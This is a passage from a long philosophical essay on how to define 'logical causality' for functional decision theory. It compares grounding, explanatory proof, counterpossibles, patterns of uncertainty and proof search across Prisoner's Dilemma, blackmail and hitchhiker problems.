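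*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time. The probabilities act as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A separate process slowly proves theorems while traders buy and sell shares. Traders can use any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

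This condition forces the prices to follow patterns. Suppose the market always priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 8 cents. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader could keep buying these shares and make money indefinitely. So if no fast method can predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents for large n. A logical inductor can also learn that two statements exclude each other, such as "this program returns 0" and "this program returns 1", before anyone has finished running the program.

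This is roughly what our agent needs, because she has to know how A and B bear on C while unsure of all three. But the guarantees are about long sequences of statements, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". On any particular day, the algorithm could be wrong about the probabilities of three particular statements and about which of them are independent.

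### Guess, check and rewind

Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (March 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for functional decision theory. The agent starts by guessing a graph of the relevant logical facts. She then checks the independences it predicts against her own probabilities and revises the graph until the two agree. Hebbar considers several ways to define an intervention on the finished graph. He accepts that a proper formalization would have to eliminate the initial guess.

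One of his examples of a downstream fact is that there are exactly two cases in which a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart. The two cases are 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. To see how the procedure could give this fact a place, imagine an agent who knows about 3 and 5 but has not worked out the following:

E: 3³ and 5² are 2 apart.

F: Some further pair of powers is 2 apart.

N: Exactly two pairs are 2 apart.

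She may well treat E and F as independent, and both affect how likely she thinks N is. This gives the graph

E → N ← F

which agrees with the intuition that there are two pairs because of what the pairs are, and not the other way round.

However, most of us already know that 27 − 25 = 2. A statement with a probability of 1 is independent of every other statement, so we have no pattern of dependence from which to infer direction. Hebbar proposes using the probabilities an agent assigned before she knew the answer. A logical inductor can look these up from an earlier day.

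Rewinding must make the agent forget the answer but not how the answer bears on other facts. This seems feasible for a distant digit of π, because we can understand "exactly one of A and B" for years without computing either digit. It is much less clear for 3³ and 5², because someone who cannot yet subtract 25 from 27 probably has no useful opinions about how many pairs of powers are 2 apart. Hebbar mentions this difficulty and thinks crude methods might work in practice, but he does not offer a specific way of forgetting. Even when several earlier days are suitable, the agent's probabilities may imply different independences on different days.

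### Similarity without probabilities

Hebbar also suggests a method that requires no forgetting. It draws on Janzing and Schölkopf's theory for finding causal links between single objects, such as two texts, without repeated observations.

The theory uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two strings have information in common if describing them together takes less than describing them separately. Their algorithmic mutual information is

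I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. If two long essays are nearly identical, a program that prints both is not much longer than one that prints the first. We would conclude that one author copied the other or that both copied someone else.

Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic Markov condition restates the causal Markov condition for strings. Given the shortest description of a string's direct causes, strings that are not its effects contain no further information about it. We can therefore use the information that strings share to look for arrows, much as we use probabilities.

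In one of their examples, two people each write down the same first thousand binary digits of π, beginning 11001001000011111. Such a long match would usually suggest that they had been in contact. But a short program can print these digits, so the strings share little information, and the two people could easily have had the same idea independently.

This is the right result for the two people, but it means that plain Kolmogorov complexity is unsuitable for logical facts. A short program can print the first million digits of π, and another can print the first million primes. A single logical fact is either true or false, which takes almost no space to describe. The measure doesn't count how long a program runs, so it leaves out the work that makes mathematics difficult.

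Hebbar therefore compares proofs. Informally, two facts are related if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes fewer lines than proving each separately. For example, if the shortest proof of A takes 100 lines, the shortest proof of B takes 80, and they have nothing in common, then proving both takes 180 lines, and A and B are unrelated. If C is "A and B", the obvious proof of C takes 181 lines and includes the proofs of both A and B. Proving A and C together then saves 100 lines, and proving B and C together saves 80. C is therefore related to both A and B, which are unrelated to each other, so the arrows again meet at C.

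This measure can even break the tie when C is "exactly one of A and B is true". If A is true and B is false, the obvious proof of C consists of a proof of A and a refutation of B, so it shares lines with both. But this depends on C having no shorter proof. If someone found a 10-line proof of C, the shortest proof of A might use C and the refutation of B, and the arrows would no longer clearly meet at C.

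### Getting a direction from a symmetric measure

Mutual information has no direction, because x contains as much information about y as y contains about x, up to a constant. Likewise, two proofs share the same number of lines whichever we list first. So if we consider only two facts, such as the greatest common divisor of two numbers and their least common multiple, we cannot use shared information to infer which one depends on the other. We need at least a third fact, and even then many graphs remain equivalent.

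*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) states that, for strings, the algorithmic Markov condition identifies only a class of equivalent graphs, because information is symmetric, and that choosing between them requires another postulate. Janzing and Schölkopf postulate that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect contain no information about each other.

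To illustrate the postulate, suppose a factory machine has two settings, short and long, and cuts rods whose lengths vary a little around 10 cm or 20 cm. We can describe this simply from cause to effect by giving the frequency of each setting and then the lengths it produces. We could also start with the lengths, which form two clusters, and add a rule that gives the probability of each setting at each length. But this rule would have to switch from short to long at about 15 cm, midway between the clusters. If the lengths came first and a separate mechanism chose the settings, this match would be an unexplained coincidence. The simpler description therefore has the arrow running from the setting to the length.

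This reasoning is plausible for physical causes because different processes often produce the source and the mechanism. The facts of arithmetic all follow from the same axioms, not from separate processes, so we have less reason to be suspicious when two of them match.

Computing time might provide a direction instead. The symmetry of information fails if we count only programs that finish within a fixed time, and Janzing and Schölkopf mention a model in which the probability of the effect given the cause is easy to compute, but the probability of the cause given the effect is very hard to compute. Multiplying two large primes also takes far less work than factoring their product by the usual methods, so the arrow would run from the primes to the product. But then the arrow depends on which algorithms exist, as it did when we chose the fastest program for finding a divisor.

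### What counts as a shared proof

Almost all proofs in arithmetic share something, if only the axioms. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss a similar problem in genetics, where two unrelated people have very similar genomes because both are human. We have to treat the human genome as background before we can detect that two people are cousins. For theorems, we would similarly have to decide which axioms and lemmas count as background. One mathematician might take for granted a lemma that another sees as the only connection between two results.

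Shared proofs also cannot represent negative dependence. A commenter on Hebbar's post points out that proving one fact never makes another harder to prove, so the measure has no negative values. Probabilities can represent negative dependence. For example, if our agent learns that "A and B" is false, A becomes evidence against B.

Hebbar would prefer to compare heuristic arguments, because people often become confident of a statement without a proof. For example, mathematicians estimate how many twin primes there are by treating the primes as randomly scattered with a known density. Such arguments can also lower confidence in a statement, so they might capture negative dependence. He doesn't say in his post how to measure the length of a heuristic argument or what two of them share. He would also want to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitive idea of logical causality. This is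 a sensible test of a definition, but if the intuitions come from judgements about Newcomb's problem, the graphs are not independent evidence for the verdict they are meant to support.

An agent would also struggle to use this method before making a decision. To find out what the shortest proof of "my function returns one box" shares with other proofs, she must have the proof, and by then she already knows what she will do. The method based on probabilities, by contrast, stops working once she knows the answer.

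### More facts, fewer graphs

One objection to this approach is that the same probabilities often fit several graphs, which give different results under intervention. Hebbar replies that real graphs are rich. In *A simple rule for causation* (2026), he recommends looking for something related to X but independent of Y. If we find one, X is not upstream of Y, because anything related to X should also be related to what X influences. For example, a person's laziness affects whether he carries an umbrella but is unrelated to rain, so carrying an umbrella is not upstream of rain.

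The rule also works for the powers of 3 and 5. Let F be the claim that there is some further pair. F is related to the total but independent of whether 3³ and 5² are 2 apart, so the total is not upstream of that fact.

The rule is much more useful for excluding arrows than for establishing them. No pattern among three variables can rule out the possibility that X and Y merely have a common cause. To become confident that X is upstream of Y, we have to search for counterexamples and fail to find any. Even this can mislead us if X has no measurable causes apart from those it shares with Y.

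Influences can also cancel out. A good thermostat heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone, so the temperature an hour ago no longer predicts the temperature now, although the earlier temperature influences the later one. Such cancellation is unusual in nature but common in things people design. It also explains the tie between the digits. If B is false, C has the same truth value as A, and if B is true, C has the opposite one. When B has probability exactly 1/2, the two effects cancel, and we would wrongly conclude from the rule that A is not upstream of C.

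### Choosing the basic questions

A further problem is that logical facts often determine one another completely. An agent who knows some arithmetic gives the same probability to "this 200-digit number is divisible by 6" and "this 200-digit number is divisible by 2 and by 3". Once she learns either, learning the other gives her no further information. She therefore cannot use independence to order the two, although many philosophers would put one before the other. An agent who has not yet noticed the equivalence might infer an arrow, but its direction would come from the gaps in her knowledge.

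Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, notes that Pearl's methods lack tools for variables that largely determine one another, unless we can experiment, and that they begin with a list of variables somebody has already chosen. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason carefully about the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts with a set of possibilities and considers every way of dividing it up.

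For A and B there are four possibilities: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. A factorization is a set of basic questions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. "Is A true?" and "Is B true?" form a factorization. So do "Is A true?" and "Is exactly one of them true?", since the answers to these also tell us about B. There are four factorizations in all:

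- A, B
- A, exactly one
- B, exactly one
- The single question of which possibility is actual

One question comes before another if the basic questions that settle the first are among those that settle the second. If A and B are basic, "exactly one" (whether exactly one of A and B is true) comes after both. If A and "exactly one" are basic instead, B comes after both. So changing which questions are basic reverses the arrow between B and "exactly one".

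In Garrabrant's theory, basic questions must be independent, so probabilities can narrow this choice. This requirement replaces an arbitrary list of variables with a definite test, but the test doesn't always single out one factorization. If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, A is not independent of whether exactly one of them is true, so those two questions can't both be basic. The only factorization into two questions that passes the test is A and B. If each has a probability of 1/2, all the factorizations pass.

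The number of factorizations also grows very quickly. Three yes-or-no facts give 8 possibilities, which have 1,681 factorizations, and four facts give 16 possibilities, which have 181,880,899,201. Garrabrant's main results cover only finite sets, but arithmetic has infinitely many facts. For logical facts, only one of the possibilities is consistent, so the agent has to include impossible ones, and which ones she includes depends on what she has not yet ruled out.

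### Whose uncertainty?

Two agents can follow the same procedure and draw different arrows, each consistent with her own probabilities. Suppose one agent gives A and B a probability of 0.6 each and treats them as independent. As before, she puts C, "exactly one of A and B", downstream. A second agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.48, but treats A and C as independent. She knows that B is true when exactly one of A and C is, so she gives B a probability of 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.48, or 0.504, and puts B downstream.

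In this case, evidence can settle the dispute. If the agents check many pairs of digits and the digits of π and √2 behave as if unrelated, A and C will both be true about 24% of the time, not the 28.8% the second agent expects. Logical inductors are designed to learn from such statistics. But a decision problem may depend on a single fact, such as what one function returns on one input. The agents then have to decide which other facts are similar enough to count as evidence, and they could reasonably disagree.

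More thinking does not always help either. In the long run, a logical inductor gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every statement it can refute a probability of 0. Any two logical inductors therefore eventually agree about these statements, but by then the statements are independent of everything and the patterns have disappeared. The agents need to agree earlier, while their probabilities still depend on what each has happened to prove. If one of them learns that C is true, for example, A and B stop being independent for her, because exactly one of A and B must then be true.

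Even if a defender accepts that the graph is subjective, like the agent's probabilities, a problem remains. Those probabilities determine what the agent should infer when she learns a fact, and for the hiker and the ranger this differed from what would change under an intervention.

Hebbar answers that the rules of conditional independence are the only part of causality he cares about, and that they are enough to make logical causality usable. Jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, denies that there are any further facts for such a graph to represent. On this view, there are no facts about what would follow if a program returned something other than its actual output, so a theory that needs such facts is ill-defined. Hebbar could reply that an agent who has not yet decided is not supposing anything she knows to be false. This seems right, but if she is already almost certain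 of her choice, his procedure requires her to rewind to when she knew less, and the arrows she gets describe what she would have inferred then.

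## The candidates applied to the same prediction problems

Each of these relations orders some logical facts. An agent facing a predictor needs to know only whether the predictor's output is downstream of her own. We can compare the relations by applying them to the same problems.

In three of the problems, the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without an arrow from the agent's output to the other player's move, defecting earns the agent 1 more whatever the other player does. The fourth problem has no other player and concerns a proof about the agent's own future.

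### An exact copy

Suppose the other player is a predictor who runs an exact copy of the agent's program on the same input and makes the move the copy returns. As with the identical twins, the graph needs only one node for the program's output, and the agent cooperates. This result is compatible with all the candidate relations but requires none of them, because the graph has no arrow between two logical facts.

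Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* gives a more striking example. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each time the agent can press a green button. She gets $1,000 if at least two of the copies press it, and loses $1 for each copy that does. If a single node represents all three copies' decisions, pressing is worth $997. A CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press considers changing only her own act, so she expects pressing to lose her $1 and doesn't press.

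### A different program with the same output

Now suppose the predictor uses a program of her own. Both programs receive the scores 5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The agent's program returns "cooperate" if the first score is larger than the second. The predictor's program subtracts the second score from the first and returns "cooperate" if the result is positive. We can prove from the definitions of "larger" and subtraction that the two programs always agree.

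Under the grounding rules, each output holds because of a particular run of the program that produced it. The proof of agreement looks like the missing link between the two. But "the programs agree on 5 and 3" means that there is some output that both return. This holds because the agent's program returns "cooperate" and the predictor's program returns "cooperate":

Agent's output → The programs agree on 5 and 3 ← Predictor's output

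The theorem that the agent and the predictor always agree is a generalisation, so it lies even further downstream. If we set the agent's output to "defect" in the grounding graph, the theorem becomes false and the predictor's output stays the same, so an agent who used this graph would defect. FDT needs the theorem to stay true and the predictor's output to change.

An explanatory proof gives a different graph with the same verdict. The natural explanation of each output starts from the scores and the definitions:

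Agent's output ← Scores and definitions → Predictor's output

Intervening on the agent's output cuts the arrow into it and leaves the predictor's output unchanged. We could instead prove one output from the other. The agent's program returned "cooperate", so 5 is larger than 3, so 5 − 3 is positive, so the predictor's program also returned "cooperate". But every step is reversible, and nothing in the shared definitions favours either direction. Intervening on the definitions would not help either. Changing what "larger" means would change both outputs, but it would also disturb the comparison of payoffs that the agent relies on.

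Without running any program, the predictor could prove that every program of a certain kind cooperates in this game, and then check that the agent's program is of that kind. If instances ground generalisations, the agent's output is upstream of this theorem, but no path leads from the theorem to the prediction. The predictor responds to having found a proof, and a proof exists because of a particular string of symbols, not because the theorem is true. The agent therefore defects. If general laws explain their instances, as Lange's example of the charged wire suggests, the theorem is upstream of the agent's output. Intervening on the output cuts that arrow, so the agent defects on this view too.

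The other relations also fail here. Neither program calls the other, so the order of computation gives no arrow. An ontological order would at most rank the programs as objects. The counterpossible "if the agent's program returned 'defect', so would the predictor's" is true if we hold the agreement fixed and false if we hold the predictor's subtraction fixed, and a structural equation only records which one we chose. Patterns of uncertainty give no arrow once the agent has proved that the programs agree, because anything related to one output is then related to the other.

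### An opponent who mirrors the agent 80% of the time

Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They want a graph in which a random source X decides between the two:

Agent's output → Opponent's move ← X

The expected payoffs are then

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent cooperates. If the opponent mirrored her less than 75% of the time, she should defect.

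More of the relations give an arrow in this problem, because the opponent's rule refers to the agent's output. If the opponent's program calls the agent's, the order of computation puts the agent upstream. An explanatory proof that follows the definition of the opponent's move does too. Whether grounding gives an arrow depends on how we state the facts. "The opponent cooperates" could mean "the agent cooperates and X gives mirror, or the agent defects and X gives reverse", in which case the agent's output helps to ground it. But if the sentence describes a coded run of the opponent's program, grounding gives no arrow.

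Patterns of uncertainty usually work too. Suppose the agent thinks she has a 0.9 chance of cooperating and treats X as independent of her choice. The opponent then cooperates with probability 0.74, and the probability that the opponent cooperates and X says "mirror" is 0.72. If X and the opponent's move were independent, that probability would be 0.74 × 0.8, or about 0.59. X is therefore related to the opponent's move but not to the agent's, so the arrows meet at the opponent. But if the agent gives herself a 0.5 chance of cooperating, X is independent of each move. A graph whose arrows meet at the agent's output would then fit equally well, as with the digits of π and √2.

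An opponent could also match the agent 80% of the time by using a rough sketch of her reasoning, or her place of birth. The order of computation gives no arrow in either case, although only the sketch reflects how she thinks.

### Burning ten dollars

The termite letter is an example of XOR blackmail, a problem also from Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true.) In their version, a researcher sends the message to a share-trading AI system to ask it for $100 million. A scandal replaces the termites, with a probability of 0.4% and a cost of $150 million. A system that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal and loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

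Hebbar removes the researcher and the message. Early in life, the agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not upstream of her death. Should she burn it?

The grounding rules treat "exactly one" as a compound of the two facts:

Burns $10 → Exactly one happens ← Dies soon

No path leads from burning the money to survival, so the agent can keep her $10, provided that her procedure also stops treating "exactly one happens" as fixed. The order of computation gives no arrow from burning to death either. Before she found the proof, she would probably have treated the two events as independent, and her probabilities would have given the same graph as the grounding rules. Once she has the proof, each event determines the other, so her probabilities no longer show a direction. The counterpossible "if she burned the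 money, she would live" is true if we hold the proved statement fixed, but false if we hold her death fixed.

Hebbar suspects the problem could never arise, because it is hard to see how anyone could deduce such a statement unless burning the money did affect her death.

### The results side by side

| Relation | Exact copy | Different program | 80% mirror | Burning $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | One node: cooperate | No arrow: defect | Arrow if the move's definition mentions the agent: cooperate | No arrow: keep it |
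| Ontological dependence | One node: cooperate | No arrow: defect | No arrow between outputs: defect | No arrow: keep it |
| Explanatory proof | One node: cooperate | Arrows from shared definitions: defect | Arrow: cooperate | Depends on the proof |
| Counterpossibles | One node: cooperate | Depends on what we hold fixed | Arrow if the opponent's rule stays fixed: cooperate | Depends on what we hold fixed |
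| Structural equations | One node: cooperate | The modeller chooses | The modeller chooses | The modeller chooses |
| Order of computation | One node: cooperate | No arrow unless one program calls the other: defect | Arrow: cooperate | No arrow: keep it |
| Patterns of uncertainty | One node: cooperate | No direction after the proof | Arrow unless she is evenly split or certain: cooperate | No arrow before the proof: keep it |

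Against the five requirements, the relations compare as follows.

| Relation | Direction | Separability | Reach | Availability | Independence from the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Yes, from parts to compounds | Only with added equations | Rarely connects two programs | Partly | Yes |
| Ontological dependence | Disputed | No rule for outputs | Objects, not outputs | Yes, given a theory of the objects | Yes |
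| Explanatory proof | Disputed | No | Limited | Needs the proof first | Yes |
| Counterpossibles | Only if we assume one | Depends on what we hold fixed | Wide | Only with rules for what to hold fixed | At risk |
| Structural equations | Only if we assume one | Yes | Wide | Only if someone supplies them | At risk |
| Order of computation | Yes, within a program | Yes, for well-behaved programs | Programs that call each other | Usually | Yes |
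| Patterns of uncertainty | Sometimes | Yes, given a graph | Wide | Only before she knows the answer | Yes, unless intuition selects the graph |

Counterpossibles and structural equations can cover almost any predictor, but only because we can choose what to hold fixed or which equation to write. Someone who already wants the agent to cooperate can choose whatever leads her to cooperate.

### Four ways to use a finished graph

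Parfit's hitchhiker shows why an agent that already has a graph must still decide what an intervention on a logical fact involves. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting what she will do offers to take her to town if she will pay on arrival. In Hebbar's version, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1.

Does my algorithm pay? → Driver's prediction → In town

If the agent sets the first node to "yes", the driver rescues her and she pays, for a total of 999. If she sets it to "no", the driver leaves her behind and she gets 0. But by the time payment is due, she is already in town. If she holds that fixed, refusing is worth 1,000 and paying 999.

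In a causal graph this conflict doesn't arise, because whatever is downstream of an act is still in the future and she can't have observed it. In a logical graph, she can observe something downstream of the output she is choosing. Hebbar therefore separates two questions. Does the intervention cut the arrows leading into her output? And does it make her forget what she has observed downstream? The answers give four versions of the logical do-operator, with these results for the hitchhiker:

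| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuses | Pays |
| Keep incoming arrows | Refuses | Pays |

An agent who keeps the arrows and remembers everything is following ordinary evidential decision theory. The hitchhiker also pays under Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, because it does not condition on her observations.

Cutting makes no difference to the hitchhiker, but it can matter in the problem of the $10. Suppose some earlier fact settles both whether the agent burns the money and whether she dies:

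Burns $10 ← Earlier fact → Dies soon

If she keeps the incoming arrow, burning the money is evidence about the earlier fact and therefore about her survival, so she burns it. If she cuts the arrow, she keeps the money. In the grounding graph, "exactly one happens" is downstream of burning. Forgetting that fact removes the connection, so she keeps the money whether or not she cuts any arrows. Hebbar isn't sure whether an agent who forgets downstream facts should also cut the incoming arrows.

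### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version of updateless decision theory needs no graph. It treats the whole environment as a program that contains the agent's program and computes an outcome. For each outcome, from best to worst, the procedure goes through the available policies and checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent's program returns this policy, the environment returns this outcome". It returns the first policy with such a proof.

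They apply it to a blackmailer who has stolen the agent's original source code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if the code shows that the agent will pay. In millions of dollars, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150. The search starts with 0 and finds no proof that paying leads to it, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, since the agent inside the blackmailer's calculation would refuse too. So it returns "refuse".

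The search can also handle the predictor with a different program. Agreement between the two programs has no direction, but it is enough to prove "if I cooperate, I get 2". For the same reason, if arithmetic proved that exactly one of burning the $10 and dying would happen, it would also prove that burning implies survival, and the agent would burn the money. The method fails on the 80% mirror because the opponent is random, so the agent can't prove which outcome would follow from its action. The procedure also needs an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy, not a practical algorithm.

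The method has a more basic problem with impossible suppositions. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which is best for a program that always returns Low. We can prove in arithmetic that this program does not return Med. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so we can also prove "if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3". If the search checks Med before High, it reports Med as the best policy, although Med leads to an outcome worth 2. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program is an agent at all, or whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as one.

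The procedure avoids this problem when it is choosing its own policy. If arithmetic proved that the procedure would not return Med, and the procedure returned Med because of that proof, then arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the procedure never returns a policy because of a proof that it won't.

An agent without an oracle, who acts on the first suitable proof she finds, lacks this protection. A comment on Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* shows how such an agent can talk herself out of a good option. Suppose she can take $5 or $10, and let S be the sentence "if I take the $10, I end up with less than $5". Her code makes her take the $5 if she proves S, and she knows her code. She reasons:

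1. Suppose I can prove S. Then I take the $5.
2. So I don't take the $10, which makes S true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proves a statement like the third line, it proves S itself. So she proves S and takes the $5. The usual fix is the "chicken rule", which makes an agent do the opposite of anything she proves she will do. According to the same comment, the rule fails on another problem, Troll Bridge.

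The direction of dependence also matters in a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Although it is the better predictor, it gets less money because it adapts to the human's number, in effect treating that number as upstream of its own. If the human had responded to the agent's policy instead, the agent could have written 9.

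### Conditioning on one's own output

An agent who is still deliberating can be uncertain what her program will return, so she could condition on each possible output without drawing any arrows. Under this evidential method, she cooperates with the exact copy, the different program and the 80% mirror. She also burns the $10 and cooperates with an opponent who matches her 80% of the time by knowing where she was born.

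The method breaks down if she is certain of her output, because conditioning on any other output would mean dividing by zero. A little uncertainty does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her. She therefore values that option at −$900 and takes the $1.

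One commenter on Taylor's post would treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. An agent could then have a probability for what follows from an act she is certain she won't perform. This avoids dividing by zero but doesn't specify what those probabilities should be.

The evidential pattern can also be turned into arrows. In a comment on a causal theory that uses logical inductors, Tetraspace Grouping discusses a "law of logical causality", on which any event that changes an agent's probability for her own act counts as downstream of that act. Suppose she has received the blackmail letter. If she learned that there was a disaster, she would infer that she isn't going to pay, so the disaster counts as downstream of her act and she pays. The law gives the arrows a clear direction, but that direction makes a causal agent behave like an evidential one.

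### Changing what the agent supposes

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) proposes a way to avoid asking what would follow if a fixed function returned something else. We replace the agent's function f with a similar function f′ that does return the other output, and make the same replacement in every process linked to the agent's decision. This gives a consistent description of a different agent in a suitably different world.

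Sometimes we have to erase information before comparing choices. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million will therefore take only box B, so she has nothing left to decide. Chris_Leong erases both what the agent sees and what she will do, then compares the kinds of agent that remain. Agents who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and those who take both leave with $1,000.

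He leaves open how similar f′ must be to f, and we need to know which processes are linked before we can replace anything in them. The answer can also depend on what we erase. If the agent with $10 still has her proof, the only consistent descriptions are "burns the $10 and lives" and "keeps the $10 and dies", so she burns it. If we erase the proof, she has no reason to burn the money.

Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. It wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y, although A always returns X. One answer is that there is no fact about this. While choosing, the robot was merely uncertain, and it could use ordinary "if ... then" statements as the proof-based procedure does. Taylor now prefers the other answer, that if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been different, perhaps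 B, and it would have seen B when it looked. A world where programmers wrote B contains no contradiction.

This works well for a predictor who has read the agent's code, because different code would have physically led to a different prediction. It works less well for twins whose programmers never met, because if one twin's programmers had written different code, the other twin would be the same. Another problem is that many programs would have taken Y, and some of them might belong to very unusual worlds. A commenter imagines a robot that has learned from long experience that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. The likeliest worlds in which its code makes it go right might be ones where going right pays 100, so it would go right for a reason that has nothing to do with its actual situation. Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are stranger still, because they require us to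 suppose both that a program designed to get the most money goes right and that going right really does get the most.

A commenter on *$1000 USD Prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals* calls Taylor's second answer promising but asks what could justify it. The commenter thinks any attempt to say what counterfactuals are, and why we want them, is circular.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses only possible worlds. His account is partly a response to a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you will not raise your arm. You are certain that the past and the laws determine everything you do.

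| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, and raising your arm pays more whether P is true or false. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1, while if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. Kment concludes that you should hold fixed whatever your decision does not affect, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. This agrees with EDT if you are certain that those facts determine your act, and with CDT if you are certain that they leave it open.

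Kment's notion of causation includes grounding, so we can apply his account to our problems. If the agent's decision neither causes nor grounds her program's output, we hold that output fixed, and it determines what she does. She then gets the evidential answers, cooperating in all three games and burning the $10. Someone who thinks her decision does ground the output would hold different facts fixed, so the account still relies on a view about the direction of dependence.

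It also makes the options' values jump abruptly. Suppose you face Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and you think box B is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past gives one of your options a 99.99% chance but does not guarantee it, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are certain that the past guarantees your choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Kment answers that each option's value depends on how likely box B is to be full assuming that the option is compatible with the past, and that this probability jumps too.

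### Arrows as tools

Defenders of logical graphs could say that all this is too much to require of an arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, "transient, useful, and possibly quite representationally thin". The agent uses them to compare her options and discards them after choosing. On this view, an arrow from her output to a prediction can help her choose without describing how mathematical truths depend on one another.

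This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a metaphysical foundation, but we still need to know which notes to write. Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by how much utility their followers get. If we draw the arrows only because they lead to choices with high utility, we cannot also use them to show which choices have high utility. People also disagree about which choices count as successes. Schwarz thinks someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, and considers FDT's advice to refuse insane. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such cases that agents who refuse rarely get blackmailed.

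They also compare the theories only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They haven't found a fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that fairness is hard to define. For example, if someone punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, and a CDT agent might win.

Records of past games can't settle the matter, because opponents who predict from birthplaces can have the same record as the mirrors. An experiment that assigns programs to players at random before the game could help settle it. Players assigned to cooperate would do better on average against the mirrors, but players assigned to defect would earn 1 more on average against the opponents who use birthplaces, because changing a player's program doesn't change where she was born. This would give us a reason, independent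 of which choice we already favour, to draw one arrow and leave out the other.

However, the arrows it justifies are physical. For twins with no causal connection, the result again depends on whether we reprogram one or both, but we were supposed to use the logical arrow to decide whether to treat them as one.
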